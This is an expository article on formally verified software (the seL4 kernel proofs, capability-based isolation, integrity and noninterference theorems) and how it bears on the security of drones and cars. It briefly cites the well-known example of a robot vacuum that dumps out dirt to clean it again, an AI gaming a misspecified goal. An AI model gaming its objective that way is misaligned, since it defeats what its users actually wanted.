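# Formally verified kernels, compilers and vehicle software as a security foundation for autonomous systems

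## Formal verification and the security of autonomous machines

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program satisfies a specification on every input the specification covers. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. A few programs that real machines depend on now have such proofs. The best known are the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a research program called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), in which researchers put verified software on a small quadcopter and then on a helicopter that can fly without a crew.

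Drones, self-driving cars and other autonomous machines are an obvious use for formally verified software because attackers have good reasons to target them. But verifying these machines is difficult because many of their decisions are increasingly made by learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An example is a neural network that interprets camera images. Nobody has a complete specification for such a component, so a proof about it can cover only some of what people want from it.

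### Why drones and cars are hard to secure

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the program, embedded systems (computers inside larger devices, such as vehicles) traditionally relied for security on obscurity and air gaps, meaning they had no network connection. Both protections have weakened because vehicles now receive data and updates by radio and run commodity software that attackers can obtain and analyze.

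There is also a great deal of this software, though estimates vary widely. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are smart, convenient, and open to cyberattacks* gives over 100 million lines of code per vehicle. Mathias Dehm, the security chief of the parts supplier Continental, puts a modern autonomous vehicle at 650 million in an interview with Automotive Interiors World. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines in *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) and applies it to mainstream operating systems. For a car with 100 million lines, even one bug per thousand would mean about 100,000 bugs. The estimate is rough and most bugs are of no use to an attacker, but an attacker needs very few. In January 2026, contestants at a three-day automotive hacking competition demonstrated 76 previously unknown vulnerabilities, by the organisers' count in *Pwn2Own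 Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026).

Monolithic software adds to the risk because an attacker who breaks into any one piece gains free access to the whole system. DARPA's researchers found that the quadcopter ran off-the-shelf software of this kind. Many older code bases are also monolithic.

A hijacked car can run somebody over, so the harm from an attack can go beyond leaked data. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, classes vehicles as cyber-physical systems, in which software and moving parts depend on each other, and warns that security flaws could affect safety. One widely reported hack led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles. Governments worry about hostile states as well as criminals. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Miller (2026) warned of espionage and, in a military crisis,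 sabotage. The United States already restricts Chinese components in car connectivity systems and Chinese code in some types of car software.

### Testing and proof

People trust most software because it has been tested, but the number of possible inputs limits what testing can do. A program that takes a single 32-bit number has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a computer that runs a billion tests a second can try them all in under five seconds. With a second 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and the same computer needs more than 580 years. A flight controller reads many such numbers many times a second, and its response to each depends on what came before. Testers therefore try only a sample of the possible inputs. This works tolerably well against accidents, because the inputs a machine meets by chance tend to resemble the tested ones, but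 much less well against an attacker searching for untested inputs.

A proof avoids checking inputs one by one by reasoning about all of them together. For example, a routine might average two 32-bit whole numbers, a and b, where 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The obvious code adds them and halves the sum, but a 32-bit register cannot hold a number above 2³² − 1, so a larger sum wraps round to a small number and the average comes out wrong. Tests that use only small values will miss this error. The programmer can avoid it by writing a + (b − a)/2 instead, rounding the half down. Since a ≤ b, the difference b − a is not negative, and it fits in the register. Half of it is at most the whole, so adding the half to a gives at most b, which also fits. Algebra shows that the result equals the average, rounded down. This proof covers about nine billion billion pairs of inputs without anyone running the program.

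However, the theorem covers only pairs with a ≤ b. If another part of the software passes the numbers in the wrong order, the answer is wrong even though the theorem is still true.

Proofs about real software are too long to check by eye, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Examples include Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, and Isabelle/HOL, which the seL4 proofs use. The check is the same whether the proof was written by a careful mathematician, a careless one, or a machine.

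Formal verification is especially useful for parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. Every message from outside passes through a parser, and DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty ones. HACMS researchers verified parsers to ensure they would behave as intended on all possible inputs, including those crafted by an attacker.

No proof can establish that a specification is good because, as Heiser explains, people's expectations of a system are informal, and a proof can only relate one formal statement to another. Proving that the specification itself has particular properties, such as keeping secrets, comes closer, but somebody still has to think of those properties. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency issued an advisory about the drone autopilot PX4, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026). The protocol that carries commands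 to the drone does not by default require senders to prove who they are, according to the vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), although operators can switch on a signing feature that does. Even if a programmer proved that the autopilot follows the default protocol perfectly, the drone would still accept commands from unauthenticated senders.

### Small kernels and the trusted computing base

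Nobody has formally verified anything close to 100 million lines of vehicle code. The usual approach is to design the system so that its security depends on a small part, then prove that part correct. The trusted computing base is everything, including hardware, that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

On a mainstream operating system, the trusted computing base is very large. The kernel, the core that runs with full hardware privilege, can read or overwrite anything in the machine, and it contains device drivers, file systems and network code as well as the basic machinery. A microkernel keeps only the few functions that need full privilege and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Heiser puts seL4, a microkernel, at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and a typical monolithic kernel at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. The microkernel also isolates components, so that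 one can affect or observe another only through permitted channels. A fault in a network driver should therefore not spread to other components.

A kernel's small size makes a proof feasible, but does not by itself make the kernel trustworthy. Heiser notes that three commercial microkernel-based systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have all had critical vulnerabilities. Heiser excludes a proved kernel from the trusted computing base because users need not take on trust what has been proved. Under the definition above, the kernel remains part of that base because the system still fails if the kernel does, but the proof gives users much better grounds for relying on it.

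The compiler normally belongs in the trusted computing base too, since it can turn correct source code into faulty machine code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) presents the verified compiler CompCert alongside seL4 as a major example of practical verification, but notes that both took substantial resources.

### Security and safety

These proofs mostly serve security rather than safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. It gives the example of a message that might change in transit. To catch random noise, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it. An adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. *AI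 Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) describes how aviation, nuclear energy and several other industries have long kept the two goals separate. A car can be safe in normal driving and still be open to remote hacking that causes a crash.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the distinction matters much less than this suggests. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), she discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A mechanical limiter on the spin rate would protect the centrifuges equally well from a worm and from a confused operator. In her view, intent only adds a few more ways of reaching the same dangerous state.

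Leveson also argues that accidents happen in systems where every component meets its requirements. This is a problem for formal verification, which establishes that components meet their requirements. One of her examples is an automatic braking system on an airliner. During landing, the wheel sensors may briefly register zero speed, as if the aircraft had already stopped, and the controller then fails to brake. An attacker who forged the sensor reading could cause the same failure, and in both cases the controller's code could still meet its specification.

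The limiter example is persuasive about remedies, but intent changes the odds. Many engineers would tolerate a fault that chance would trigger once in ten million flights, but that frequency no longer measures the risk once somebody learns to trigger the fault on purpose. A proof over all inputs does not depend on how often each input occurs, which is much of its appeal for security work.

### Verified substrates and the 2015 research priorities

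*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), an influential research agenda, includes the idea of building AI systems on formally verified software. A version was circulating by January 2015, *AI Magazine* published the article that December, and the accompanying open letter collected over 8,000 signatures. The article divides the problem of making AI robust into four parts: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against manipulation, and continued human control.

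In their discussion of verification, Russell and colleagues give two examples of recent progress. The first is seL4, "a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel". They write that the proof that seL4 matches its specification gives strong assurance that the kernel will not crash or do anything unsafe. Although they call the kernel complete, seL4 is not a whole operating system and comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. The second is HACMS, which they describe as a "clean-slate, formal methods-based approach" to a set of high-assurance software tools. They write that it "should be possible to build AI systems on top of verified substrates" and also to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, particularly if designers build them from components whose separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole. The article gives no example of an AI system running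 on either foundation.

Russell and colleagues explain why the second half of the programme is harder than the first. The correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine model, in which the processor's designers have specified what each instruction does to memory and registers. A robot, however, acts in an environment that its designer knows only in part. Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to verify instead that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For a car, that could mean proving that it brakes whenever its internal map shows an obstacle ahead. The proof would not cover whether the map shows every obstacle, which is left to the learned component.

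Learning theory also offers "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which Russell and colleagues consider weak for this purpose. Such a guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned function errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. In the simplest textbook case, where the learner picks a function from a finite set H that fits all the training data, the guarantee holds once the number of examples reaches (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings, so ln|H| can be as large as 22 million, and guaranteeing an error rate of at most one in a thousand this way would take about 22 billion labelled examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, but without this guarantee. The guarantee also applies only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

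Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." In the averaging routine, φ was a ≤ b and ψ was the correct average. A verified system can still behave badly if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to require. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. For a network that recognises pedestrians, no one can write down the requirement at all, because no one can state, as a condition on pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian.

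Russell and colleagues expect verified low-level systems to reduce flaws of the type behind Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two vulnerabilities in widely used software, but say that such systems cannot eliminate all security flaws. A companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, expresses more doubt. It raises the possibility that good software-engineering standards would do more for large AI systems than formal proof, or that proof would be too expensive for the teams that most needed it.

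Some attacks on an autonomous vehicle do not require breaking into its kernel. Examples from NHTSA's list of sensor risks include forged GPS signals, altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false positives in machine-learning software. The kernel can enforce its rules correctly while the car misreads the road. The same limit applies to the invoice-handling software agents in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026). The kernel controls which functions each agent can call but does not check whether a particular call is right, so an agent authorized to approve payments can approve a false invoice.

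In the opposite case, an intruder who has taken over a car's entertainment system tries to get past the isolation that separates it from the brakes, and a proof of that isolation can be decisive. Most attacks on a working machine will fall somewhere between these two cases, so the question is how much of an autonomous system's security can rest on proved code when its central behaviour is learned.

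## How the seL4 kernel was proved to match its specification

In 2009, Heiser and twelve colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4 follows its specification. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. A team at UCLA had tried in the 1970s but finished only about a fifth of its proofs, and the simplifications it made to keep the proof manageable made its kernel about ten times slower.

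Heiser and colleagues proved functional correctness, meaning that the specification allows everything the code does. They used three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last, and proved that each conforms to the one before it.

### Three descriptions of the kernel

The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, defines what the kernel does in response to each system call (a request from a program) and each interrupt (a signal from a device). It specifies every detail that programs can see, such as the binary format of a request and the error messages, but leaves open how the kernel achieves the result. Its data structures are sets, lists, trees and functions. Where several outcomes are acceptable, it permits all of them. For example, the scheduler decides which thread of program execution gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, it may pick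 any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does no work.

The executable specification describes how the kernel works. In it, the scheduler searches one queue per priority, starting from the highest, and threads of equal priority take turns. The kernel's programmers wrote a 5,700-line prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool automatically translated it into Isabelle to produce the specification. The programmers also connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran ordinary compiled programs on it, so they could try out the design while it was still easy to change. A mistake in the translation tool would not undermine the theorem, which relates the Isabelle text to the C code and does not involve the Haskell.

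The prototype could not serve as the finished kernel. Haskell programs need supporting code much larger than seL4 itself, which the team would also have had to verify. That code also reclaims unused memory in a way that makes it unsuitable for real-time work. The programmers therefore rewrote the kernel by hand in 8,700 lines of C, plus 600 lines of assembly language for operations that C cannot express.

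To prove anything about the C code, the team first had to define in Isabelle what a C program means. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, describes a model in which memory is a function from addresses to bytes, as it is on the real machine. A parser reads the C source into Isabelle. Wherever the code follows a pointer (a stored memory address), the parser adds an obligation to prove that the pointer is not null (empty) and is correctly aligned.

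The proof covers about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. It leaves out the 1,200 lines that boot the kernel and all assembly code. In 2009 it also left out the version for Intel processors and a hand-optimised path for sending short messages. The team assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct.

One theorem shows that the executable specification refines the abstract specification, and a second shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Because refinement is transitive, the C code also refines the abstract specification. The two proofs use different formal frameworks. In *Refinement in the formal verification of seL4*, Klein, Sewell and Winwood map both into a common framework to combine the two results.

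### Forward simulation

A concrete system refines an abstract one if every behaviour of the concrete system is also a behaviour of the abstract one. A behaviour is a whole run, which may have any number of steps, so nobody can check the runs one by one. Forward simulation is a condition on single steps, and *Verifying an Operating System Kernel* (Norrish, 2007) presents it as sufficient for refinement.

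Let s and t stand for states of the abstract system, and s′ and t′ for states of the concrete one. The person doing the proof chooses a relation R that links each concrete state to the abstract states it can represent. The condition is then:

If R(s, s′) and s′ → t′, then there is some t such that s → t and R(t, t′).

Whenever a concrete state matches an abstract state and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step that makes the states match again. Every starting state of the concrete system must also match a starting state of the abstract one, and matching states must look identical to user programs. Then, for any run of the C code, one can build step by step an abstract run that looks the same to user programs.

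The proof shows that every step the C code takes matches a step the specification allows. If it showed only that the C code could match every step in the specification, the code could also do things the specification doesn't allow, such as giving an attacker control.

A program that has crashed has no next state, so a condition about all its next states holds trivially. In Norrish's early version, a failing program therefore counted as refining anything, and the team needed a separate proof that the kernel does not fail. Cock, Klein and Sewell, in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, solve this by attaching a flag to each computation that records whether it can fail, and requiring that the concrete version can fail only where the abstract version can. Once they have shown that the abstract kernel never fails, it follows that the executable specification never fails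 either.

The steps also include those that user programs take between system calls. The 2009 model makes almost no assumptions about these programs and lets them change any memory they can reach, in any way. The theorem therefore holds whether the programs are correct, faulty or malicious.

### A worked example

A simplified scheduler shows how the condition works. Suppose a drone has three runnable threads, for the camera, the motors and the radio. The abstract state contains the set of runnable threads and the name of the current one. The C code keeps the runnable threads in a single queue. It runs the first thread in the queue and moves it to the back, or runs the idle thread if the queue is empty. R holds if the queue contains exactly the threads in the set and both states have the same current thread.

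| | Abstract state | Concrete state |
|---|---|---|
| Before | s: runnable {camera, motors, radio}; current: idle | s′: queue [motors, radio, camera]; current: idle |
| After | t: runnable {camera, motors, radio}; current: motors | t′: queue [radio, camera, motors]; current: motors |

The C code's only possible step is to run the motors thread. The abstract scheduler has four possible steps, since it may pick any of the three threads or the idle thread. One of these also picks the motors thread, and R holds again afterwards.

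The same argument works for a queue of any length. The first thread in the queue belongs to the runnable set because R held beforehand, so the abstract scheduler may pick it. Moving it to the back does not change which threads the queue contains. If the queue is empty, the C code picks the idle thread, which the abstract scheduler always allows.

Now suppose the radio thread stops to wait for a message, but the programmer forgot to write the code that takes the thread out of the queue. The abstract step removes the radio thread from the runnable set, but the queue still contains it. No abstract step leads to a matching state, so the proof fails until somebody fixes the code.

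The abstract scheduler makes it easy to see that the current thread is always either runnable or idle. If the C code could reach a state where this was false, forward simulation would give a matching abstract state with the same current thread and runnable threads. The property would be false there too, which is impossible. The same reasoning covers any Hoare triple, which is a property of the form "if P holds before this operation, Q holds after it". People can therefore prove such properties about the shorter specification and rely on them for the C code.

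Some properties do not carry down from the abstract specification. The abstract scheduler may choose the idle thread forever, so it does not guarantee that the radio ever runs. The queue does guarantee this, but somebody would have to prove it about the queue itself. Secrecy is harder still, because a programmer could order the queue according to a secret bit. The specification would permit either order, yet a thread that watched the order could learn the bit. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, had to remove such choices from the abstract specification before they could prove that seL4 keeps information confidential.

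### Invariants

The scheduler example assumed that the queue was intact. Real queues are chains of records joined by pointers, and if one pointer is wrong, the code may loop forever or treat unrelated data as a thread. The step condition would fail in such a state. The team ruled out these states by proving invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the kernel can reach. To prove an invariant, they showed that it holds at the start and that every operation preserves it.

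Heiser and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants and sorted them into four groups. Low-level memory invariants include that no two kernel objects overlap. Typing invariants ensure that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Data-structure invariants cover, for example, the links in a list. The rest concern the kernel's own algorithms. One is that if a permission to reply to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread is waiting for a reply.

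About 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof went into invariants, and about 20% into showing that the steps match. Invariants took so much effort mainly because code anywhere in the kernel could break them. For example, proving that the scheduler's queues stay intact requires checking every piece of code that writes to memory, even code unrelated to scheduling. Adding a feature means proving its invariants for all the old code, as well as proving the old invariants for the new code. Cock and colleagues suspected that this had made the total effort grow with the square of the kernel's size.

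The longest chain of invariants in the proof for a single operation concerns the reuse of memory. A program running on seL4 can hold a capability for a block of free memory. A capability is an unforgeable token, managed by the kernel, that gives its holder stated rights over one object. The program can use this capability to have the kernel turn parts of the block into kernel objects, such as the record that describes a thread. The kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities, in which the capabilities for the new objects descend from the capability for the block.

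The program may later need the block for something else. If a kernel pointer still led to an old object there, the kernel could treat the new contents as a thread record, and an attacker who chose those contents might take over the machine. Checking for such pointers directly would require searching all of kernel memory. Instead, seL4 checks only whether the block's capability has any children in the tree, which takes a single pointer comparison.

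The invariants show that this quick check for children is enough. Any capability for an object in the block would be a descendant of the block's capability, so if there are no children, no such capability exists. Every object that refers to other objects has a capability, so the objects left in the block don't refer to any others. References in the kernel can be traced in both directions, so no other objects refer to them either. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory.

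### From the executable specification to C

The second refinement proof took much less effort because the executable specification closely resembles the C code. Winwood and colleagues matched the two function by function. If a piece of the specification matches a piece of C, and the pieces that follow them also match, a general rule combines the two results. The team proved no invariants about the C code itself and usually took the facts they needed about it from the first proof.

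The main example is a function that moves a capability from one slot in a table to another and then repairs the links to its neighbours. The specification checks that each of four pointers is not null before using it. The C code omits two of these checks to save time, so the proof has to show that those two pointers can never be null. The proof of the whole function is 25 lines long, but it relies on many general lemmas.

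How hard a function was to verify in this second stage depended mostly on how far its C code differed from the specification. Deleting a capability has by far the most complex semantics of any kernel operation, but its C code was straightforward to verify. A simpler operation, which overwrites several objects at once and treats them as plain bytes, was harder to verify.

### Designing a kernel for proof

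The team designed seL4 from scratch with the proof in mind, and several design decisions removed whole categories of proof work.

A program that wants seL4 to create an object must explicitly supply the memory, through capabilities for free blocks. Most kernels instead take memory from a heap, a pool they keep for when they need space. Because seL4 has no heap, the kernel itself can never run out of memory, and the proof has to show only that the allocation mechanism works, not that any policy for sharing out memory is sensible.

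Interruptions complicate the proof because the kernel briefly breaks its own invariants. Adding an item to a doubly linked list, for example, means changing several pointers, and the list is malformed until the last change. If other code could run partway through, the proof would have to cover every way the two could interleave. The verified version of seL4 therefore runs on a single processor and keeps interrupts off for most of the time it spends in the kernel. A few long operations, such as deleting an object, check for waiting interrupts at chosen points. If one is waiting, the kernel records its progress in the object or the last capability to it, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation.

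The kernel also handles most system calls in two phases. It first checks the request without changing anything, then carries it out in a phase that cannot fail. It never has to undo half-finished work, so the team had no undo code to verify. The kernel's only device driver is a small one for the timer.

The programmers also had to write C without taking the address of a local variable, calling a function through a pointer, using "goto", or letting one case of a "switch" statement fall through to the next. The first restriction was the most inconvenient, because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results, but it let the proof treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory. For data that packs several values into one machine word, the team wrote a tool that generates both the C code and the proof that the code is correct.

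These restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. On the same processor, Heiser and colleagues measured 224 cycles for seL4 to send a message one way, against 206 for OKL4, a related kernel with hand-written assembly code for this task. The seL4 figure came from the optimised path that the proof did not yet cover.

### Defects that testing and proof found

The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The bugs included missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and assumptions that did not always hold. In an earlier stage of this work, Cock and colleagues counted about ten conceptual mistakes that would have led to crashes or security exploits. Most of the bugs were typing or copying errors, but most of those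 would have been equally serious.

By the time verification of the C code began in earnest, testing and student projects had found 16 defects in it. The proof found another 144. These were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and places the programmers had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of code compared the result with null instead. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because work on the first proof had already removed those.

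The ratio of nine to one exaggerates the advantage of proof over testing. Winwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested the C code intensively, because the team planned to verify it. The 160 defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines, far above Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three for mainstream operating systems, and ordinary testing would surely have found many of them. Two other findings are better evidence for proof. The executable specification had been tested a fair amount as a running prototype but still contained many simple typing errors. The fast message path had also been running for some time when the team verified it, and the proof uncovered a few defects that arose in rare cases. Fixing them increased the time per message from 224 cycles to 259, and Klein and colleagues later reduced it to 227.

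Since 2009, according to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code.

### What the theorem excludes

If the proof's assumptions hold, functional correctness rules out several kinds of fault that attackers commonly exploit. Heiser and colleagues list the following in a 2010 version of their article:

| Fault | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Code injection | The kernel never runs foreign code as part of itself |
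| Buffer overflow | Every array access stays within the array |
| Null-pointer access | The kernel never follows a null pointer |
| Ill-typed pointer access | Pointers lead to the expected type of object, even where the code bypasses C's type rules |
| Memory leaks and premature reuse | The kernel keeps track of all its memory and never frees any that is still in use |
| Endless loops | Every system call finishes |
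| Arithmetic errors | Division by zero, harmful overflow and similar errors never occur |
| Unchecked arguments | A malformed request produces the specified error message and cannot crash the kernel |

The protection against memory leaks comes partly from the kernel's design and partly from the proof. The theorem covers only the kernel, so a faulty driver can still freeze a device. Every system call finishes, but the theorem gives no upper bound on how long one can take.

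The theorem also does not show that the specification is a good one. The 2009 abstract specification, for example, allows the scheduler to pick the idle thread every time, so a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy that part of it. The real kernel does run programs, because its C code also refines the executable specification, which includes queues and priorities. The abstract specification sets no scheduling policy, so an engineer who needs the flight controller to run before the camera would have to rely on the executable one.

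Heiser and colleagues accept the objection that the code may have the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are expressed in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. This is a fair answer, although 4,900 lines of formal logic is still a lot to read, and few engineers can read it. The project therefore still tests verified code to check that the specified behaviour is what the developers intended. Klein and colleagues later proved access-control and information-flow properties of the specification.

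## How seL4 keeps components apart

A kernel can match its specification and still let one program overwrite another, if the specification allows it. The seL4 specification requires a capability for almost every kind of access, and Klein and colleagues proved what this guarantees to programs running on the kernel.

In this example, a small drone runs three components on one processor. The camera software runs on Linux in a virtual machine, an environment that behaves like a separate computer. An encryption component holds a secret key and operates the radio, encrypting pictures for the ground station and decrypting the operator's commands. A flight controller reads the motion sensors and drives the motors. Linux is far too large to be free of bugs, so the designer should assume that an attacker will take over the camera software and ask what the attacker could reach from there.

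### Capabilities and memory

The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in tables that the program cannot edit. The program refers to a capability by its position, for example "send this message using slot 5", and the request fails if slot 5 is empty. An attacker who tries every slot number will find only capabilities that the program already holds. According to the *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026), the only system call that needs no capability is the one that gives up the rest of the caller's turn on the processor.

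The holder of a capability can copy it or derive one with fewer rights. If a program asks for more rights than the original has, the kernel silently reduces the request. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes all its descendants, whichever component holds them, and leaves the original in place. A component that has lent out access can therefore take it back without the borrower's cooperation.

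Capabilities also control memory. At boot, the kernel gives the first program capabilities for all the free memory, which seL4 calls "untyped". That program can retype pieces of it into kernel objects or into frames, the blocks that hold programs' own data. It can also split the untyped memory among subsystems that each manage their own share. If the camera's subsystem receives 512 megabytes, it can use it all without taking any from the flight controller. When a program revokes everything in a region and reuses it, the kernel first fills the region with zeros so the new owner cannot read the old data.

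### Address spaces and channels

When a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in page tables to find the physical memory behind it. A program can add a frame (a block of physical memory) to an address space only if it holds capabilities for both, and a read-only capability for the frame allows only a read-only page table entry. Drivers control most devices by reading and writing special addresses, called registers, so a driver on seL4 can be an ordinary program with a capability for its device's registers.

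Components can communicate by sharing a frame or by sending short messages through an endpoint, where the sender normally waits until a receiver is ready. An endpoint capability may include the "grant" right, which lets the sender pass capabilities with the message. Whoever sets up the endpoint can attach a number, called a badge, to each client's capability. The kernel delivers the badge with every message, and the client cannot change it, so the receiver knows which client is calling. A notification only sets a flag and wakes a waiting thread, and the sender never waits.

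The drone's designer could distribute capabilities as follows:

| Object | Camera virtual machine | Encryption component | Flight controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software's memory, camera registers | Read, write | None | None |
| Picture buffer | Read, write | Read | None |
| "Picture ready" notification | Signal | Wait | None |
| Encryption component's memory (including the key), radio registers | None | Read, write | None |
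| Command buffer | None | Read, write | Read |
| "Command ready" notification | None | Signal | Wait |
| Flight controller's memory, motor and sensor registers | None | None | Read, write |

### What a compromised camera can reach

When seL4 runs Linux in a virtual machine, seL4 uses a processor mode with more privilege than the Linux kernel has. Linux manages its own page tables, but the processor translates the resulting addresses again, using tables that seL4 controls. Some operations, such as using a device that exists only in software, require software outside the virtual machine. When Linux attempts one of these, the processor stops Linux, and seL4 sends a message to a virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program that imitates the missing hardware.

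Each virtual machine has its own monitor. Heiser (2025) points out in *The seL4 Microkernel* that the monitor therefore needs no more trust than the Linux system it serves. An attacker who breaks out of Linux into the monitor gains only the monitor's capabilities, which concern the same virtual machine.

An attacker who controls both the camera's Linux kernel and its monitor can watch the pictures and forge new ones. They cannot read the key, because they have no capability for the memory frame that contains it and so cannot add that frame to their address space. They have no channel to the flight controller. They also cannot fill up a queue by repeatedly signalling "picture ready", because the signals merge into one flag until the encryption component checks it.

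The attacker's best remaining route is the picture buffer, where they control every byte and can change the bytes while the encryption component is reading them. If that component copies the picture and encrypts it as plain bytes, the attacker can only send false pictures to the ground. If it instead interprets the picture format and has a bug, the attacker may take it over, along with the key, the radio and the command buffer, and then send forged commands to the flight controller. The kernel would permit every step, because each uses a capability in the table. The design still helps a great deal, because the flight controller's safety from the camera now depends on one small program instead of all of Linux.

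An attacker could also make the camera store a picture on top of the flight controller's code, because many devices write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks devices' memory accesses, can confine the camera to its own memory frames. Heiser relies on one when reusing Linux drivers. The original security proofs assume that no device has direct memory access.

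### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose the whole drone ran on Linux, and the camera software could ask the encryption program to encrypt a picture and save it under a file name the camera software supplied. An attacker who controlled the camera software could supply the name of the flight controller's settings file. A file name identifies a file but carries no right to use it, so Linux would check whether the encryption program had permission to write to that file. If it did, the encryption program would overwrite the settings, even though the camera software could not have done so itself.

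With capabilities, the camera would instead pass the encryption component a capability for the place where the result should go, and the encryption component would use that capability to write it. The camera has no capability for the settings, so it cannot direct the write there. Heiser concludes that mainstream systems, which check a list of permitted users for each object, are prone to these attacks and that seL4 is not.

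This is true of the kernel's own interface, but programs running on the kernel can reintroduce the problem. If the encryption component let clients choose among its buffers by number, the camera could request a buffer meant for the flight controller, and the component would write to it using its own capability. Badges let the component check which client sent a request, but a programmer has to write that check correctly.

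### Integrity

The integrity theorem covers every request the camera could make, whereas tracing attacks one at a time could miss some. To state the theorem, Klein and colleagues give each object in the system a label, such as Camera, Encryption or Flight, and define a policy that lists the authority each label has over the others. A kernel state conforms to the policy if no component has more authority in that state than the policy gives it.

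Let p be the policy, s the state before one step of the system, and s′ the state after it. If s conforms to p, two things follow:

- **Authority confinement:** s′ also conforms to p.
- **Integrity:** every difference between s and s′ is a change that p allows the running component to make.

*seL4 enforces integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) describes these two results as upper bounds on how authority may change and on what a component may write. The first guarantees that the state after a step, s′, still conforms to the policy p, so both results apply again to the next step, and so on for any number of steps. The drone's policy gives Camera no authority over Flight, so even a million system calls by the camera leave the flight controller's memory unchanged, whatever code the attacker runs. The camera can still wake the encryption component, because the policy lets it signal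 "picture ready".

The theorems apply only to policies in which the running component does not have full control over another label and no label has the grant right over another. The drone's components therefore cannot pass capabilities to each other in flight, and its designer has to set up all the buffers at the start. Each label also has full authority over itself, so if the designer gave the camera and the flight controller the same label, the theorems would not show that either is protected from the other.

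The system's initial state must also conform to the policy. Developers can describe the intended distribution of capabilities in a language called capDL, and a start-up program then creates that distribution. Klein and colleagues proved that this program, as designed, either produces the described state or halts the system, but they had not yet verified its C code.

### Confidentiality

Comparing the states before and after a step shows what a component wrote but not what information it received. Klein and colleagues therefore use a form of noninterference, which compares two runs. Two states look the same to a component if they agree on everything the component can observe, including anything the kernel would reveal to it.

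The theorem applies to any two states, s and t, that look the same to P and have the same scheduling data. If the policy allows information to flow from Q to P, the theorem also requires s and t to look the same to Q. Under these conditions, if s steps to s′ and t steps to t′, then s′ and t′ still look the same to P.

For the drone, let P be the camera, and let the two runs differ only in the secret key:

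| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Same to the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Key A; camera memory M | Key B; camera memory M | Yes |
| Encryption component runs | Encrypted picture X; camera memory M | Encrypted picture Y; camera memory M | Yes |
| Camera runs | Camera memory M′ | Camera memory M′ | Yes |

The encrypted pictures differ between the two runs, but the camera cannot observe them, so it computes from the same data in both and gets the same result, M′. However long the runs continue, nothing in the camera's memory depends on the key, so the attacker cannot work out even one bit of the key from that memory.

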